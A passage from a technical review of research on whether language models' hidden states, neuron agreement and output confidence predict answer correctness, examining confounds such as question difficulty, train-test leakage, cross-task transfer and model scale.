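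The training worked well on average. Before it, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (*r* = 0.04). Afterwards, the probe's confidence had a correlation of 0.73 on topics that were not in the training data. An untrained probe produces meaningless numbers, so the first figure uses stated confidence instead, and the two figures differ in method as well as in stage of training.

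Yax and colleagues then asked whether the trained confidence was following accuracy or something that usually goes with it. They defined output consistency as

1 − *H* / ln *M*

where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the *M* options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

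On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test questions were very similar to the training questions, while the medical test questions came from different specialities than the training ones.

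Distance from the training data explains much of the difference. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on other arithmetic questions but followed consistency on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as the questions became less similar to the training data (*r* = 0.49). Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns from the training questions how well it does on particular topics, much as an outside observer could, and that on unfamiliar topics it relies instead on how concentrated its own answers are.

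A model can learn a falsehood as firmly as a truth, and its hidden states may look the same in both cases. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) find that one kind of false answer has hidden states that largely overlap with those of true answers, and standard detection methods fail on it. Another kind forms separate clusters and is easy to detect. The paper concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether that thing is true. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) explains this by arguing that a decision to refuse a question must exist somewhere in the model, but correctness is a relation between the answer and the world, which the model need not represent.

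For multiple-choice questions, a user can calculate consistency from the probabilities of the options, so a trained estimate of it adds little. In long reasoning, many different chains can lead to the same result, so measuring consistency requires sampling many answers. A probe that predicted consistency from a single answer could avoid most of that sampling, even if it detected no errors that a majority vote would miss. Yax and colleagues didn't test reasoning tasks, so we don't know whether their result applies to such tasks.

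## Do these signals track the answer or the difficulty of the question?

When researchers pool answers to many questions, much of the internal signals' predictive power comes from tracking how hard each question is. The signals are much weaker when researchers compare right and wrong answers to the same question, and in several tests they disappear. Most probe results don't come from within-question comparisons, but NAD's accuracy gains do, because best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same question.

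### How difficulty produces a high AUROC

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two questions with ten answers each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten get a score of 1. Only one answer to the second question is right, and all ten get a score of 0. The score's AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 answers but 0.5 within each question.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled figure into two parts:

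AUROC(pooled) = *λ* × AUROC(within questions) + (1 − *λ*) × AUROC(between questions)

*λ* is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. The example has 100 right-wrong pairs, and 18 of them are from the same question. The score ranks 81 of the other 82 correctly, so the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.99, or about 0.9.

*λ* shrinks as the number of questions grows. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on AIME and GPQA, only about 1% of pairs came from the same question. At that share, improving a score from chance to perfect at choosing between answers to the same question would raise its pooled AUROC by only 0.005. With one answer per question, *λ* is zero, and the pooled AUROC does not measure this ability.

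Bulut also measured how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether an answer is right. Bulut scored each of 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems by the share of the model's other answers to the same problem that were right. This score ignores the text of both the problem and the answer, but its AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut gives for published probes of reasoning models. Among answers to the same problem, the method always scores wrong answers higher than right ones. If three of four answers are right, each right answer scores 2/3, because two of the other three are right, while the wrong answer scores 1.

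Many published results can't rule out that the signals track the difficulty of the question rather than the correctness of the answer. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90 for predicting correctness from the path that hidden states take during an answer. But it has only three answers to each of 86 questions, and for most questions the three are all right or all wrong.

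Grouping questions by difficulty only partly controls for it. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares a probe with the model's own yes-or-no judgement of its answers to MATH problems. The probe's AUROC was higher at all five difficulty levels for all three models, by 0.021 to 0.188, so its advantage isn't limited to easy problems. However, problems at the same level still differ in difficulty, so this doesn't show that the probe can choose between two answers to the same problem.

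### What remains within a question

Zhou and colleagues tested measures of output confidence on five models with AIME and GPQA questions. The best measure was the logit gap, the difference between the raw scores of the most probable token and the twentieth most probable, averaged over the answer. Its mean within-question AUROC was 0.615, ranging from 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.674 for Qwen3-8B. When they used it to rank questions by how often the model got them right, the equivalent figure was 0.740.

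Some of that difference comes from questions that a model always or never gets right. Without them, the figure for ranking questions fell to 0.666, and the difference between it and the within-question figure was no longer statistically clear. So the logit gap is a fairly weak guide to both difficulty and correctness on the remaining questions.

The signals also reflect a question's difficulty earlier than they reflect whether a particular answer is right. The first 1,000 tokens were enough to rank questions about as well as the whole answer did, but short openings hardly separated right answers from wrong ones to the same question. The end of the answer separated them better, and a logit gap averaged over only the tokens of the final result had a within-question AUROC of 0.633. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) finds a similar pattern in hidden states, which move in much the same way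 for right and wrong solutions at first and diverge in later steps.

Bulut looked for an early signal by rebuilding a published probe that uses the hidden states of an answer's first four tokens. On mathematics problems answered by a 7-billion-parameter version of R1, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Bulut then compared answers to the same problem, using the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers among their 256. The AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed indistinguishable from chance at every point tested up to 512 tokens.

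A probe trained to ignore differences between problems did slightly better, with a within-question AUROC of 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed. On two of them, the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model answered without reasoning.

This matters for the version of NAD that chooses an answer after 32 tokens. Even a weak score, with an AUROC of 0.556, can help when picking the best of 64 answers. If scores are roughly normally distributed and half the answers to a question are right, the top-scoring answer would be right about 62% of the time. NAD's early gains on AIME are therefore possible even if early signals are as weak as Bulut found. But Bulut trained the probe on labelled answers, which NAD doesn't use, and a signal concentrated in a few problems would improve selection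 only on those problems.

### Reading the first 48 tokens

The most careful test of early hidden states is in the November 2026 version of *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, by Jan Kirin. It studies Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. Each question is a logic puzzle in which the model must use a list of facts and rules to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers to each question.

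Earlier versions of the paper read the hidden states just before the line that gives the final answer. Kirin later checked 1,557 of these answers and found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so a probe could succeed by recognising a conclusion in the text instead of predicting one. The new test uses only the first 48 tokens, and only answers that haven't yet stated a conclusion.

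In a first set of 599 questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. Prompt length and the number of steps in the proof, both known before the model writes anything, had an AUROC of 0.686 by themselves. The probe's advantage over token confidence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that hidden states contain something the output lacks.

Kirin therefore specified a new analysis in advance and ran it on 1,164 further questions. The new baseline combined token confidence with six facts about the question, including the number of rules and which option was correct. A user wouldn't know the correct option, but Kirin included it because the probe could partly recover it from the hidden states. The within-question column in the table shows how often each method ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 73 pairs from 43 questions.

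| Method | AUROC across questions | Right answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 52% |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both together | 0.734 | 69% |
| Fine-tuned text reader | 0.701 | 72% |

Across questions, the simple baseline did as well as the probe. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised the AUROC by 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain could be zero. Within questions, the baseline was close to chance and the probe was clearly better, with an interval from 64% to 83%, a result that question difficulty can't explain.

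The text reader in the last row is DeBERTa, a small language model that Kirin trained to predict correctness from the prompt and the same 48 tokens. It did about as well as the probe on both tests. Even a classifier that only counts words and letter sequences ranked the right answer higher in 75% of the pairs. The information that predicts correctness is therefore largely visible in the text, and the same may be true of the information in neuron agreement.

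The probe seems to detect how early an answer reaches its conclusion. In a larger group of 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion first in 78%. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the rest. In long mathematical reasoning, by contrast, wrong answers tend to be longer. A signal that depends on how quickly a model commits to an answer could therefore favor wrong answers on other kinds of tasks.

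The within-question result also hasn't been replicated elsewhere. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the probe ranked the right answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs. On a related version of the model, the figure was 57% of 102 pairs. Both intervals include the 50% expected by chance, so these tests neither confirm the effect nor rule it out.

Kirin then tested whether the early probe helps decide which answers to trust once all four are complete. The baseline used the number of other answers that agreed with each one, its length and confidence, and features of the question. Adding the probe changed the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over different numbers of accepted answers, by −0.0004 on the logic puzzles and +0.0004 on GSM8K. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. This suggests that the probe's main advantage is being available early, but because the baseline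 combined several signals, the result doesn't show that agreement alone makes the probe redundant. Kirin also tried to steer the model towards better answers, without success, but used directions from older probes.

### Leakage between training and test data

Mistakes in the design of a test can inflate a probe's accuracy far more than difficulty does. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two such mistakes in earlier work on predicting which of two replies a person preferred. That task is different, but tests that use right and wrong answers could contain the same mistakes.

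The first version reported that a small network picked the preferred reply 95.2% of the time. Kirin had trained it with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first, and the network had learned to favour the first reply. In a rerun, its accuracy was 94.9% in the original order and 19.2% with the replies swapped. Averaging the scores over both orders lowered its accuracy to 64.7%.

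A linear probe classified differences between the hidden states of two replies, and the data contained every difference twice, once as *A* − *B* and once as *B* − *A*. Kirin had split these rows at random, so one version could be in the training data and the other in the test data. A linear probe with no constant term that classifies one version correctly always classifies the other correctly too. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split lowered the probe's accuracy from 84.5% to 61.5%.

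When a study uses many answers per question, a probe can memorise which questions the model usually gets right if answers to the same question appear in both the training and test data. Keeping all answers to a question in the same split prevents this, but the probe can still detect difficulty in new questions.

### Would another model's hidden states do as well?

In *Masked by Consensus* (ACL 2026), Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues ask whether a model's own hidden states predict its correctness better than another model's do. They might, for example, show a question to Llama and train a probe on Llama's hidden states to predict whether Qwen will answer correctly. If this probe works as well as one trained on Qwen's own states, the prediction doesn't depend on anything private to Qwen.

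The researchers tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Across all the questions, a model's own states did not consistently predict its correctness better than another model's states did. Gemma-2-9B's own states did better by about 0.02 AUROC on factual questions, but they were also generally the best outside source for predicting the other models' correctness, so Gemma may simply represent questions better.

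Any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe that detects when Llama is right will usually be correct about Qwen as well. This overlap could hide a private signal, so Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

On those questions, a model's own states did better than another model's in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. The advantage appeared in the middle layers and grew towards the later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts. A model's own states had no such advantage in mathematics, and on one of the two mathematics datasets another model's states usually did better.

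The private signal is small even for facts. Ashuach and colleagues also report each lead as a share of the distance to a perfect AUROC, which lets us calculate the AUROCs. On factual questions, probes on a model's own states score about 0.74 to 0.80 overall, but only about 0.50 to 0.57 where the models disagree. Little signal remains once the questions that both models find easy or hard are removed. Correctness may also be unusually hard to predict on the remaining questions, because a model is likely to be uncertain about them.

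### Removing prompt length from a code probe

A study of code illustrates a further limitation of probes that read only the question. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, and it solved 40.1% at the first attempt. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted success with an AUROC of 0.881.

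Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657, so Di Cicco removed its effect from the hidden states. Di Cicco fitted a straight line to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in a hidden state from prompt length, then subtracted the prediction. If the line predicts 0.8 for a 600-token prompt and the actual value is 0.9, the probe receives 0.1. The probe's AUROC fell only to 0.842.

This shows that the probe does much more than measure prompt length. It could still be tracking difficulty, because a short prompt can describe a hard task. LiveCodeBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, but the study doesn't control for these labels. Hidden states can contain information about difficulty. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) used linear models to predict, from the hidden states of four models, how many tokens a Qwen model would write on a competition problem. The predictions had rank correlations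 of 0.77 to 0.79 with the actual lengths.

A stronger control would include everything visible in the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* proposes a baseline classifier that uses features such as a question's year, subject, length and keywords. Only the probe's improvement over this baseline would count as evidence of information inside the model. The paper notes that most probing studies omit this comparison.

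Di Cicco's probe gives every attempt at a task the same score, because every attempt starts from the same prompt and the same hidden state. The probe therefore can't help with best-of-N selection, even with a control of this kind, but it could help decide how many attempts to make.

Zhou and colleagues use early output confidence in this way. Their method generates answers to a question until 32 have confident enough openings, so questions on which the model starts out uncertain get more answers. It then gives more weight to votes from answers with a high logit gap over the last 500 tokens. Accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 78.4% without the weighting and 78.7% for a majority vote over 256 answers. The method used 82% fewer tokens than the 256-answer vote. Most of this saving comes from the lower target rather than from recognising difficulty, since 32 answers to every question would take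 only about an eighth as many tokens as 256.

### False answers that look like facts

Hidden states can also reflect how familiar a subject is to the model. Cheang and colleagues use this to explain why some false answers look like true ones inside the model. A model that wrongly gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is probably drawing on a strong association between Obama and that city, but it has no such association to draw on when it gives a wrong birthplace for someone unfamiliar.

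The researchers asked two models for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in Wikidata. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. For LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 of the 8,787 errors were associated.

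The table shows the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers in LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views (last row) measure how well known a person is and require no access to the model, yet they detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probe does. Questions about obscure people are hard, so a detector can do well just by recognising that a person is obscure. Page views are useless for detecting associated errors, and the probe detects them much less well than unassociated ones, though still better than chance.

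The sorting method may exaggerate the contrast. By definition, every associated error depends strongly on the person's name. Correct answers also do on average, so the sorting itself creates some resemblance between the two groups. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention measurements. They found the same resemblance when they altered the hidden states directly. That evidence is more independent, but it still uses errors sorted by the same rule.

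Associated errors are also more common on familiar subjects. They made up about 29% of all errors about the best-known people, compared with about 1% of those about the least-known. A detector tested mostly on obscure facts could therefore look reliable but miss many of the errors users encounter.

Cheang and colleagues didn't measure neuron overlap, but a strong false association could easily cause the same mistake across samples, leading both NAD and a majority vote to choose the wrong answer.

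## Do the signals hold across tasks and model sizes?

Probes trained on one task often work on tasks that need similar skills, but on other tasks they rarely predict correctness better than the model's output confidence does. Neuron agreement needs no training, but it works only where right answers resemble each other more than wrong ones do. Researchers have tested neuron agreement only on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but they have tested other internal signals of correctness on open models with up to about 120 billion parameters.

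### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to separate right answers from wrong ones on ten datasets, including trivia, film roles, mathematics and common-sense puzzles. They used four versions of Mistral and Llama 3 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The results depended heavily on which token the probe read. If a model answers a question about Connecticut's capital with a long sentence containing "Hartford", the probe works best on "Hartford". With Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe on the exact answer had an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 for a probe on the last token of the response. The best measure based on the model's output was the lowest raw score among the tokens of the exact answer, which had an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.71 on mathematics.

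Orgad and colleagues then trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others. They scored each transfer as the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so no probe could score below 0.5, and a probe that ranked wrong answers above right ones 70% of the time would score 0.70. Most of the scores were above 0.5, but because of this scoring, that does not by itself show that models have a general internal sign of truth. Someone who used a reversed probe to choose answers, without knowing it was reversed, would do worse than chance.

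When Orgad and colleagues subtracted the AUROC of the best output score, most of the apparent transfer disappeared, except among tasks that require recalling facts and among tasks that require common sense. They conclude that models represent truthfulness in several skill-specific ways. They could not explain why transfer between trivia and mathematics was stronger in one direction than the other.

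Within a single task, the probes helped choose among 30 answers to the same question. The gains over a majority vote reached 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions, including those where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but also gave the right answer at least once. These gains overstate how much the probes help, because a majority vote is wrong on nearly all such questions by definition.

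The hidden states also predicted some kinds of error better than others. Probes reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 when identifying questions that draw many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions that draw one consistent wrong answer. Agreement between answers also misses these consistent errors.

### Predicting success before the answer starts

A different kind of probe uses only the question. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the hidden state at the end of each question, before the model wrote anything. They averaged these states separately for the questions the model went on to answer correctly and for the rest. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and a new question's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

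They learned the direction from TriviaQA and tested it on five other datasets. The table shows its AUROC.

| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Simple sums | Olympic medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.782 | 0.645 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.858 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
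| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.670 | 0.578 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.847 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.770 | 0.499 |

The researchers compared the direction with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier that reads the question's text through a separate embedding model. On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier beat the direction for five of the six models. On birth years, cities, sums and medals, the direction beat both alternatives in 22 of 24 comparisons. One exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, where stated confidence reached 0.913. The text classifier seems to have learned which trivia questions are hard, while the hidden states contain something more general.

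The direction performed close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but worked well on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?". Arithmetic alone therefore can't be the obstacle, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may correspond to different directions. GSM8K problems take several steps, and the models got only 10.7% to 44.3% of them right. Cao and colleagues measured 84.5% accuracy on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the models in this test probably wrote out little of their working, and the result may not apply to long reasoning.

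Transfer is at least part of the problem, since probes can predict success in mathematics when their training data include it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports such predictions for mathematics and code, using hidden states from before the answer. The difficulty these probes detect is specific to the model, differs from human judgements of difficulty, and changes with how the model generates its answers. A probe may therefore need refitting for a new model or generation method, even if the questions stay the same.

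Refitting takes little data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that 160 trivia questions were enough to fit a usable direction and that 2,560 worked as well as 48,540. But because the direction, like Di Cicco's probe, reads only the question, it can't help with best-of-N selection.

### More realistic errors

False statements in test data are often easy to spot. For example, a 2023 dataset by Azaria and Mitchell contains the statement that zebras move by flying. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated Azaria and Mitchell's work with Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B. They trained a small neural network on all topics but one and tested it on the remaining topic. With Llama's best layer, the network classified 83% of the statements correctly.

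The researchers then made the false statements more plausible by choosing wrong details to which the model assigned about the same probability as the right ones. Accuracy fell to 74% for a probe trained on the old statements and 77% for one trained on the new ones. Finally, they trained and tested probes on the model's answers to TriviaQA questions, and accuracy fell to 59%.

Servedio and colleagues treat the last result as a failure to generalise to text that models write themselves. But they also kept only questions for which about half of ten sampled answers were right, so a probe could gain little by recognising hard questions. If the probe's scores are roughly normally distributed, 59% accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63, which is typical of the within-question tests described earlier. The drop from 83% to 59% therefore reflects both the realistic errors and the nearly fixed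 difficulty.

### Code in a new language

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models write programs and then judge each one with a single "Yes" or "No". To test transfer between languages, they used the same problems in Python, C++ and Java, and kept the training problems separate from the test problems. The table shows how well two signals predicted whether a program passed its tests.

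| Model | Signal | AUROC, same language | AUROC, new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Output confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| | Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Output confidence | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| | Probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |

The probes were much better than output confidence in the language they were trained on, but lost most or all of that advantage in a new language. The remaining advantage for Qwen3-Coder was not statistically significant.

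Much of the probes' signal reflected the difficulty of the problem. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem had an AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.886 for one also given the program. No method had a within-question AUROC above 0.64 when the language changed. Detecting difficulty also helps explain why correctness predictions transferred fairly well between LiveCodeBench's programming contests and BigCodeBench's more practical tasks.

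Probes were less reliable at predicting whether the model's own "Yes" or "No" was right. For gpt-oss-20b, a probe trained on LiveCodeBench had an AUROC of 0.829 on that benchmark and 0.478 on BigCodeBench. Campos and colleagues also restricted the probe to six dimensions of the hidden state that control the verdict. When the language changed, this restriction raised Qwen3-Coder's AUROC from 0.668 to 0.728 but lowered gpt-oss-20b's from 0.668 to 0.646.

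### Finding the step that went wrong

Knowing where an answer went wrong is more useful for repairing it than knowing only that it is wrong. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested both detecting wrong answers and locating the errors in them, using hard mathematics problems and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.

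They split each wrong answer into steps of at least 400 tokens, restarted the model from different points, and recorded how often the new continuations reached the right result. The failing step is the first one after which the success rate stays at or below 10%. For example, if the rate is 40% from the start, 20% after step 1, 50% after step 2, and zero after steps 3 and 4, the failing step is step 3. The drop after step 1 doesn't count because the model could still recover. If the rate is above 10% at the last point tested, the answer is a "near miss".

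A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 at both sizes. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's advantage was statistically clear but smaller than 0.05, the threshold the researchers set in advance for showing that a probe uses information from the hidden states.

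With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe for the larger model wrongly accepted 81% of the answers that a single step had ruined and 47% of the near misses. Perhaps a model continues as confidently after an unrecoverable error as it does when its reasoning is correct. But a probe trained differently, using the success rates of the continuations, tended to give ruined answers lower scores than near misses. The hidden states can support either order, so a probe's ranking of errors depends on its training.

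The researchers compared probes that locate the failing step with a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the way through an answer. With a fraction of 0.75, the rule picks step 15 of a 21-step answer. The rule is a strong baseline because failures tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. On the smaller model, a probe trained to find the failing step didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of five probes beat it, but only under one of two training set-ups. On the larger model, the only probe tested did worse than the rule in all five runs.

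These results don't prove that the hidden states lack the information. Subhnil and colleagues labeled the failing steps using only 4 to 16 continuations at each point, so some of the labels are probably wrong. Also, for about half of the answers, the hidden state they used for the final step came from an earlier step.

### What neuron agreement avoids

A probe can fail on a new task because the pattern it learned from labelled answers was specific to the old task. NAD can't fail in this way because it has no learned weights and handles each question independently.

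However, its selection rules fix the direction of the relationship in advance. The agreement rules assume that right answers overlap more with the rest of the batch, and MinAct assumes that they activate fewer neurons. Suppose that on a mathematics task, right answers have an average overlap of 0.40 with the other answers and wrong ones 0.32. On a programming task, where good solutions vary more, the averages might be 0.31 and 0.35. An agreement rule would then tend to pick wrong answers on the programming task, and the overlaps alone wouldn't reveal the change. Chen and colleagues saw this kind of reversal in neuron counts on some code tasks.

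A researcher could check the sign using labelled answers, but checking a weak signal requires many of them. If right answers score higher in 55% of right-wrong pairs, the researcher needs about 400 independent pairs for the result to be two standard errors above chance. A method that chooses its sign this way also needs labels for each new kind of task.

The strength of the signal can change too. Campos and colleagues tested using EigenScore, which measures how far the hidden states of several answers spread out, to predict whether a model solves a problem in at least half of its attempts. Like NAD, EigenScore needs no labels. The table compares its AUROC with that of output confidence.

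| Model | LiveCodeBench, EigenScore | LiveCodeBench, confidence | BigCodeBench, EigenScore | BigCodeBench, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.504 | 0.877 | 0.658 | 0.671 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.660 | 0.698 | 0.518 | 0.678 |

EigenScore was useless on LiveCodeBench for one model and on BigCodeBench for the other. A researcher who tested one model on one benchmark could have concluded that agreement works for code or that it doesn't, depending on which pair they chose. EigenScore differs from neuron overlap and ranks questions instead of answers, but the result is a reason to test NAD on each combination of model and task.

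Choosing the settings for a method that otherwise needs no labelled answers can also require them. Chen and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh, who use similar neuron sets to choose example questions, kept between 500 and 8,000 top neurons depending on the model and dataset. NAD keeps 500 throughout. If the best number varies as much for answer selection, a user would need labelled answers to find it, and it might not work for another task.

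### Which sizes researchers have tested

The next table lists the model sizes behind the main lines of evidence. For mixture-of-experts models, the size is the total number of parameters.

| Signal | Study | Parameters (billions) | Includes mixtures of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron overlap between answers | Chen and colleagues, Fudan | 4–8 | No |
| Neuron count per answer | Chen and colleagues, Pittsburgh | 3–8 | No |
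| Reuse of newly recruited neurons | *NEX* | 4–32 | No |
| Neuron count over a set of questions | Ying and colleagues | 20–200 | Yes |
| Hidden-state similarity between answers | Ontalvilla and colleagues | 8–70 | No |
| Layer agreement on one-token answers | Xie and colleagues | 7–47 | Yes |
| Late settling in long reasoning | Chen and colleagues, Virginia and Google | 20–120 | Yes |
| Probe on the question | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | 7–70 | No |
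| Probe on the exact answer | Orgad and colleagues | 7–8 | No |
| Probe on statements and answers | Servedio and colleagues | 7 | No |
| Probes and EigenScore on code | Campos and colleagues | 20–30 | Yes |
| Probe for the failing step | Subhnil and colleagues | 4–8 | No |

All these models have open weights. The study with the largest models, by Ying and colleagues, measured how many neurons a model uses over a set of questions, but didn't test whether that number identifies correct answers. None of the studies cited here tests neuron overlap between answers on a model above 8 billion parameters, a mixture-of-experts model, or a proprietary model.

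Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe their signal as strongest and most consistent in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the advantage is modest. Averaged over birth years, cities, sums and medals, the direction's AUROC is 0.80 for both the 70B and 32B models and 0.76 for the four smaller ones. The 70B model ranks fifth out of six on birth years and last on GSM8K. The models differ in training as well as size, and only one has more than 32 billion parameters.

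Other signals don't get steadily stronger as models get larger. A probe's lead over a good output score shrinks between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and NEX's correlation with accuracy was lowest for the largest models it was tested on. Results from small models could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well neuron agreement works in large ones.

A larger model would also change what NAD measures. Llama 3.3 70B has about 2.3 million neurons, so the top 500 would be 0.02% of them, compared with 0.14% in the earlier 36-layer example. A researcher could keep either the number or the percentage fixed, but these would select different sets of neurons, and the published results don't show which works better.

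In a mixture-of-experts model, two answers can share a neuron only if the model sends tokens from both through the expert that contains it, so overlap would partly measure whether the answers used the same experts. This probably matters most for the version of NAD that compares only 32 tokens, since a long answer is likely to use most of the experts at some point.

Testing a more accurate model also requires harder questions, including many that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If a model always solves 57 of 60 competition problems, a selector can affect the result on only three, which is too few to tell a useful method from luck.

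### What outsiders cannot test

Outsiders can't apply NAD, the logit lens or a probe to a closed model. They can sample answers and compare their texts, prompt the model for a confidence estimate, and use token probabilities where the company provides them. Most evidence about closed models therefore concerns external signals.

Developers can run the internal tests themselves. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested a similar probe on the company's models but released no code for repeating or adapting the method, according to Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. Campos and colleagues report that developers already use probes as first-stage monitors, and cite a 2026 paper on probes for Google's Gemini.

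An outsider could feed a closed model's answers into an open model and measure the neuron overlap there, but this wouldn't show whether the closed model's own neurons agree. The method would also require the full reasoning, which some companies hide or replace with a summary.

A developer could let outsiders partly check a claim about neuron agreement without releasing any weights. For each question, it could publish the 2,016 pairwise overlaps between 64 answers, along with each answer's length and whether it was correct. Outsiders could then rerun the selection rules, compare them with picking an answer at random and with picking the shortest, and run the within-question test. They would still have to trust the developer's calculation of the overlaps.

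## Does changing the neurons change whether the answer is right?

Changing selected neurons has raised accuracy in some experiments, but either the gains were small or the experiments lacked an important comparison. There is better evidence that a model uses an internal confidence signal when asked to check its own answer. None of these experiments changes the agreement between answers.

### Reading, causing and using

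A probe or an overlap score shows that an observer can learn something about correctness from a model's activations. It doesn't show that those activations help make the answer right, or that the model itself uses the signal, for example to notice and revise a mistake. Suppose a neuron activates whenever a question mentions an obscure person. An observer could use it to predict errors, but switching it off wouldn't give the model the missing fact. The model would be using the signal only if the neuron's activity changed what the model did, for example by making it say "I don't know".

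Researchers test causation and use by changing some activations, keeping the question and the rest of the model the same, and seeing what happens to the answer. Many changes to a network make it worse, so a fall in accuracy after switching off 50 neurons means little unless switching off 50 random neurons that are about as active does less damage. Gains in accuracy need the same control, because any disturbance changes the text a model writes, and on a short test the new text may be right by luck. Researchers also have to check other abilities, because a model can make fewer errors just by refusing more questions.

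### Transplanting neurons from a reasoning model

In the *NEX* paper, Chen and colleagues call a neuron "effective" if a model tends to reuse it after first using it during exploration, and "redundant" if not. They copied the input and output weights of both groups of neurons from the Thinking versions of two Qwen3-VL models into the matching Instruct versions. Copying the effective neurons raised average reasoning accuracy by 7.77 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.99 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. Copying the redundant neurons lowered it by 0.13 and 0.69 points, respectively.

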